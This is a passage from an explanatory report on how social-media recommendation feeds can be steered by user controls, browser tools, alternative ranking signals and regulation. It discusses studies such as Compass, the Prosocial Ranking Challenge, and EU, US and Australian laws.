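The TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues provides some evidence that an explicit request can outweigh viewing while the user keeps repeating it. The audit's accounts watched each video on the unwanted topic before marking it "Not Interested". In 10 of 15 runs, the topic still fell further than it did for accounts that only skipped the videos. When the accounts stopped pressing the button but kept watching, the topic returned in 5 of the 15 runs.

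Platforms now also accept requests in ordinary language. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced Facebook controls that let users describe their interests in their own words. According to Trattner's *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026), Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session, but that it combines these requests with existing signals. A similar feature on Threads, Meta's text-based network, has a three-day limit, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

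Even if a control responds quickly, it may apply the request incorrectly, or its effect may not last. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter asked Instagram for snowboarding, and the first clip was labelled snowboarding but showed skiing. Instagram rejected the reporter's request for fewer ads.

If someone asks for fewer disaster videos and then watches three, she may have changed her mind, or she may be doing what she wanted help to stop. Trattner proposes that a month-long pause on a topic should last the full month unless the user deliberately cancels it, while a milder "show less" request can adapt to the user's behaviour. This seems right, because a user can cancel a pause in a few seconds but may not notice if it lapses early.

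Outsiders could measure how much a user's request changes a feed with three sets of matched test accounts. The first set would ask for fewer disaster videos and skip any that appeared. The second would make the same request but watch them, and the third would watch them without asking for anything. The difference in how many disaster videos the second and third sets were shown would indicate how much effect the request has when the user's behaviour contradicts it. Weekly counts would show how long the effect lasts.

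### Tools that change the feed from outside

In the browser experiment on X, the researchers chose which posts counted as hostile and were moved down the feed. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built an extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed, that instead works from users' own wishes.

A Compass user writes down what they want to see more of or avoid, such as more science facts and fewer video-game clips. YouTube loads videos before the user reaches them, which gives Compass time to describe each one with a language model and compare it with the list. Compass removes videos the user wants to avoid. If fewer than 6% of the videos over 48 hours match something the user asked for, it searches for suitable videos in a background tab, then watches and likes them so that YouTube will recommend more. If that doesn't work, it inserts suitable videos directly into the feed.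 Compass also prompts users to reflect as they scroll. For example, someone who watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one may get a suggestion to avoid gaming.

Barua and colleagues tested Compass on 15 people, who used it for up to five half-hour sessions over 10 days. Eight had the full version, and the other seven had a version without prompts. That version adjusted the feed when they added a preference, but afterwards only when they pressed a button on a separate page.

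| Average per person | Compass | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the feed that matched what they wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Times they refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |

People with the manual version pressed the button fewer than twice on average, and one forgot the tool existed. This suggests that a control can fail because people forget to use it.

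The other results need more caution. Compass itself inserts matching videos, so their higher share is partly a result of its design. Its users felt more in control of their feeds, but their ratings of whether they had spent their time well were not clearly higher. The gap in the share of matching videos also narrowed from session to session. The researchers recruited people they knew or heard of through others, assigned them alternately rather than at random, and did not compare Compass with ordinary YouTube. Ten days is too short to tell whether people would tire of the prompts. Compass also influences its users by suggesting what they might want, although it does so openly.

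### Training the feed with clicks

Many people try to steer a feed without any tool, by liking or ignoring posts to influence later recommendations. To measure this for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. They told some people that the algorithm gave most weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it gave most weight to listening time. In a five-minute session, the first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs and the second 6.4. People who expected personal recommendations at the end also used likes and dislikes more and skipped more songs within five seconds.

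In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored songs they enjoyed to avoid getting too many like them, and some kept separate accounts for different moods.

The experiment's songs were random, so it shows that people adapt their clicks but not that doing so gets them a better feed. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives a theoretical case in which it would. The platform may mistake someone who clicks on everything they like for someone who will click on anything. If they click only on horror films, the platform classes them as a horror fan and gives them a feed that suits them better. But they have to pass over other films they would have enjoyed, and they are guessing how the algorithm works. If the platform changes what it counts, the same clicks may make the feed suit them less.

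### A two-week check of your own feed

Readers can run a simple test on any app that offers a chronological feed.

1. Before starting, write down how many minutes a day you want to spend on the app and what you want from it.
2. For the first week, use the normal ranked feed. At the same time each day, log the first 20 posts, including ads. For each one, note the topic, whether you follow the account, whether it attacks a group or person, and whether you want more posts like it (yes, no or indifferent). Copy the day's total minutes from the phone's screen-time record.
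3. For the second week, switch to the chronological feed and keep the same log. Check each day that the app has not switched back.
4. Compare the two sets of 140 posts and the average minutes per day with what you wrote at the start.
5. Decide which week you would choose to repeat, and whether you would still approve of the ranked feed's choices if the app told you why it had made each one.

Suppose you didn't want 42 of 140 posts (30%) in the first week, with the ranked feed, and 28 of 140 (20%) in the second, with the chronological feed. Your use also fell from 50 minutes a day to 35. The chronological feed seems to suit you better. But if you also wanted fewer of its posts, you may have spent less time there because it was dull. If the ranked feed showed you useful posts from people you had never heard of, you might reasonably keep it and set a time limit instead.

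One person's log can't separate the effect of the feed from everything else that changed between the weeks, such as the news or a holiday. Going back to the ranked feed for a third week helps a little, because a difference that disappears and then returns is less likely to be a coincidence. Knowing which feed you are using may also affect your ratings. Ranking can still affect the chronological week, because it may have led you to some of the accounts you follow.

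You also cannot tell from the log whether the feed has changed your opinions, because you cannot know what you would think if you had never used it. Nor can you tell what the company intended or how the feed affects other people. The ranking may show them more angry posts even if it shows you fewer.

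## Tests of what platforms and regulators can do

Users can reject posts or install an extension, but the platform still decides what its ranking formula rewards. Platforms can change that formula, and governments can make them offer alternatives or check for harm. The evidence about ranking changes is fairly good, because platforms test them on large numbers of people and some of the results have become public. There is much less evidence about what the laws do for users.

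### Survey answers and quality ratings

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) sets out what academics and staff from seven large platforms concluded at a workshop, with the public evidence for each point.

A platform can add predicted survey answers to its ranking formula. It asks a small random sample of users whether a post was worth their time, trains a model on their answers to predict what everyone else would say, and adds the prediction to each post's score. In the invented example from the opening section, a provoking post scored 0.34 and a useful one 0.20. Suppose the model predicts that 60% of users would call the useful post worth their time and 30% would say the same of the provoking one. With a weight of 0.5 on this prediction, the useful post ranks higher, by 0.50 to 0.49. With a weight below about 0.47,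 the provoking post still ranks higher.

Five of the seven platforms already used such surveys. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted survey answers to rank political posts, which reduced views of misinformation by 12%. But the predictions can be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explained only about 4% of the variation.

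Platforms also use quality ratings, in which paid raters or software judge, for example, whether a post is informative or clickbait. These ratings are the same for every viewer. Neither method directly stops a system from changing its users' tastes. Training the system with a penalty for such changes would, but the evidence for it comes from simulated users.

### Posts approved across divides

A platform can also favour posts that different groups approve of, an approach researchers call bridging-based ranking. Suppose 1,000 left-wing and 1,000 right-wing users see the same two posts. A partisan post gets likes from 60% of the left-wing users and 5% of the right-wing ones, or 650 in total. A post about local flood repairs gets likes from 30% of each group, or 600. Ranking by total likes puts the partisan post first, but ranking by the lower of the two groups' approval rates puts the flood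 post first, because its lower rate is 30% and the partisan post's is 5%.

An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments tended to be of much higher quality when a politically mixed audience engaged with them. X's Community Notes uses a similar principle to choose which corrections to show under posts. But ranking posts this way will push down a true story that embarrasses one party, because few of that party's supporters will like it.

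### Effects that take months to appear

When a company changes its feed, it can keep a small random group of users on the old version, sometimes for years. Cunningham and colleagues collected several results that changed, or were still changing, over time.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook used fewer quality ratings for some users | About 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | Less activity after two years |
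| YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time than the comparison group after three months |
| YouTube rewarded watch time as well as clicks | Fewer clicks | More users kept coming back |
| Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed | 3% less time after ten days | Still falling when the test ended |

A company that measured for only a month would have concluded that clickbait was good for business. These examples come from leaks and company statements, so they may be unusually striking. Several platforms said their survey models were also associated with better long-term retention, but no clear public evidence supports this.

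A feed can keep its users without serving them well. A system that looks further ahead can also gain more by changing people's tastes, as the formal models showed, so a company that judges its feed by two-year retention may reward it for doing this. The company should also ask both groups at the start what they want from the feed, and later whether they got it. General questions about well-being are unlikely to be sensitive enough. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after it began to reward "meaningful social interactions", and found no difference in well-being between people with the new ranking and a group kept on the old one for six months.

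### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. Three came from a competition among researchers, and the team chose the other two. A browser extension changed what volunteers saw between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. The team randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five rankings or to the platforms' normal feeds.

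| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No clear effect |
| Bridging, less toxic | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which, for example, a liberal took a typically conservative view | No clear effect |
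| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | No clear effect |
| Added news | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because people became cooler towards their own party. The rankings had no clear effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

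Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that such rankings don't necessarily conflict with a business that depends on engagement. This is a reasonable reading of the result for X, though the diverse approval ranking reduced time there. That ranking relied on a language model's predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would like, so it didn't fully test ranking by real users' approval.

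Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the added news and the challenges to stereotypes. The news ranking made people less hostile but also less satisfied, and it didn't measurably improve their knowledge of the news, which was its main purpose.

The polarisation result is fragile. It was one of ten main outcomes, its P value was below 0.05 but not reported as below 0.01, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. However, the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size on X. The extension worked only on computers and could not change what creators posted, so the effect might be larger if a platform made the change for everyone.

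### A bedtime campaign that increased late-night use

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a remedy that backfired on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it gave these videos a small ranking bonus between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. It removed the bonus once a reminder had appeared in a user's feed. The researchers then compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 whose ranking was unchanged.

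About 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the other group. During the campaign week, the campaign group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Their late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign, and their overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks.

The researchers argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect their interest in it. The reminders accidentally tested that interest, and when users watched them, the recommender began to offer related videos. After the campaign, the feed shifted towards categories that often appear alongside celebrity videos. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select, did not change. The researchers also considered whether the reminders had simply worked as advertisements for celebrities.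 In that case, users should have become especially likely to watch related videos when offered them, but they became more likely to watch videos of almost every kind.

Because the platform chose the groups at random, the campaign almost certainly increased use, but the reason is less certain. Celebrity videos rose only from 2.03% to about 2.06% of recommendations during the campaign, which seems too little to cause a 15% rise in late-night viewing. People who stay up late may also watch more gaming and anime, so the new mix of videos could be a result of the extra viewing rather than its cause. To find the cause, a platform could show reminders to two random groups and let the recommender learn from only one group's responses. If use rose only in that group, the recommender's learning would be the likely cause.

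Whichever explanation is right, a remedy can backfire, and this one would have looked successful if the test had only counted how many people watched the reminders. Any remedy that changes what people watch also gives the recommender new training data. A test should therefore measure the behaviour that the remedy is meant to change, continue for months after the remedy ends, and track what the feed recommends as well as what users do. Even then, it may underestimate the effect, because what the recommender learns from one group can change what it shows the other.

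### What EU law already requires

The broadest duties come from the EU's Digital Services Act. Some apply to online platforms in general, and others only to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Explain the main factors in the ranking, and any options for changing them, in plain language | Companies don't have to publish the exact weights or the trained model |
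| Offer a feed that doesn't use profiling (very large platforms) | The feed can still favour whatever is most popular, including provocative posts |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to minors or to public debate (very large platforms) | The company makes the first assessment itself |
| Give approved researchers data for studying those risks (very large platforms) | Records of one feed can't show how people would have changed with another |

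Profiling here means using personal data to predict someone's interests. Researchers apply for non-public data through a national regulator. Their right to request data does not let them make a platform change anyone's feed, so the most useful data would be the results of the company's own experiments. The Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta rely on the duty to assess and reduce risks.

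Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique substantially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. This is a high threshold. The experiment on X showed that switching on ranking changed people's political opinions, but a change of opinion is not in itself significant harm, and the experiment did not show that anyone's ability to decide was impaired.

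### How auditors check compliance

Very large platforms must also undergo an independent audit every year. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that auditors had checked the same rules in very different ways.

One rule says that users must be able to choose between a platform's ranking options. YouTube's auditors reported comparing recommendations before and after they changed the settings. Meta's auditors checked that the options were available and easy to reach, and their reports on Facebook and Instagram were almost identical. TikTok's auditors said they could not get enough evidence to tell whether its options had worked throughout the audit period, and they gave it a negative conclusion. The other platforms passed. This pattern is worrying because an auditor who looks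 less closely has fewer doubts to report, and platforms choose and pay their auditors.

Another rule bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Meta's auditors took this to mean the user's stated age, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 30 would count as an adult. YouTube's auditors said the company sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy but gave no figure.

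Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may describe more thorough tests. They recommend adding test accounts to the audits. For example, auditors could give the same interests to accounts registered to minors and to adults, then count the matching advertisements each group is shown. If the minors' accounts were not shown significantly fewer of them, the auditors would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

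That test could wrongly condemn a platform. A small audit can miss a real difference, and a games company may advertise beside gaming videos without knowing anything about the viewer. A more direct test would use two accounts registered to minors, one with a history of gaming videos and the other with a history of beauty videos. Auditors would play the same new video on both accounts at the same time, and repeat this with many pairs. If the advertisements consistently matched the accounts' histories, the platform would be profiling minors. Auditors would also have to guard against platforms recognising the test and adapting to it.

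### New laws and defaults

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would ban any business from designing an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on it. If adopted, it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

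*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a consumer decision. A design that keeps people scrolling could therefore break the law even if they buy nothing. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and another recent one, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

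*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the act would also let users turn off addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. The evidence supports her. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of users use their ranking controls. Meta found that only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to do so, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

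In 2024, New York and California passed laws that bar platforms from giving minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent agrees, with some exceptions. Technology companies challenged California's law, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of it while the case continued.

Australia's plan, set out in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), requires platforms to notify new and existing users and let them decide whether their default feed includes personalised recommendations. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) reports that Parliament voted for the legal framework on 25 November and that the government announced a 12-month transition. Fines could reach A$109 million. Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026) reports that most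 experts would have preferred a default feed without algorithmic recommendations.

A notification should reach more people than a setting they have to find, but its wording and the size of its buttons could still influence their choice. The government could test several versions on random groups before the law takes effect. The choice may do more for new users than for existing ones, since switching ranking off on X did not reverse the change in opinion that switching it on had caused.

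### Usefulness, speech and who decides

The simplest objection is that people would lose something they value. Twitter kept some users on a mostly chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Some may have been glad to save the time, but the users Milli and colleagues surveyed slightly preferred the ranked feed. Most people also seem to want personalised recommendations, since only about 20% of people in a six-country survey in 2025 would turn them off. The communication lecturer Lisa Harrison, who cites the survey in eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), expects those who opt out to find their new feed "feels quieter". This is a good argument for giving adults a choice instead of banning personalised feeds.

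Free speech protection is a more serious obstacle in the US. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. It left open whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A company that ranks purely by predicted clicks may therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that also promotes posts it considers informative. If platforms adopt quality ratings, as regulators may want, their feeds could become harder to regulate.

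Many people also worry about governments deciding what they see. InDaily's *Aussies given chance to opt-out of tech giant algorithms* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the draft law was "not about giving government control" when he presented it. That fairly describes the choice between feeds. But the law would also make platforms protect under-18s from material such as posts that encourage eating disorders, so the government would be deciding that some content is harmful. Many people would support that rule, but a vaguer one could lead companies to hide lawful posts to avoid a fine.

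Companies and researchers aren't neutral when they decide what a feed should promote. Stray and colleagues chose which qualities to promote, and a feed that makes people less hostile still influences them, perhaps without their noticing. A survey of users can also reflect the platform's judgement. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. According to former Facebook employees, the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A regulator could require companies to publish the questions they tried, the weight they gave to the answers and the results of their experiments, without itself deciding which posts should rank highest.
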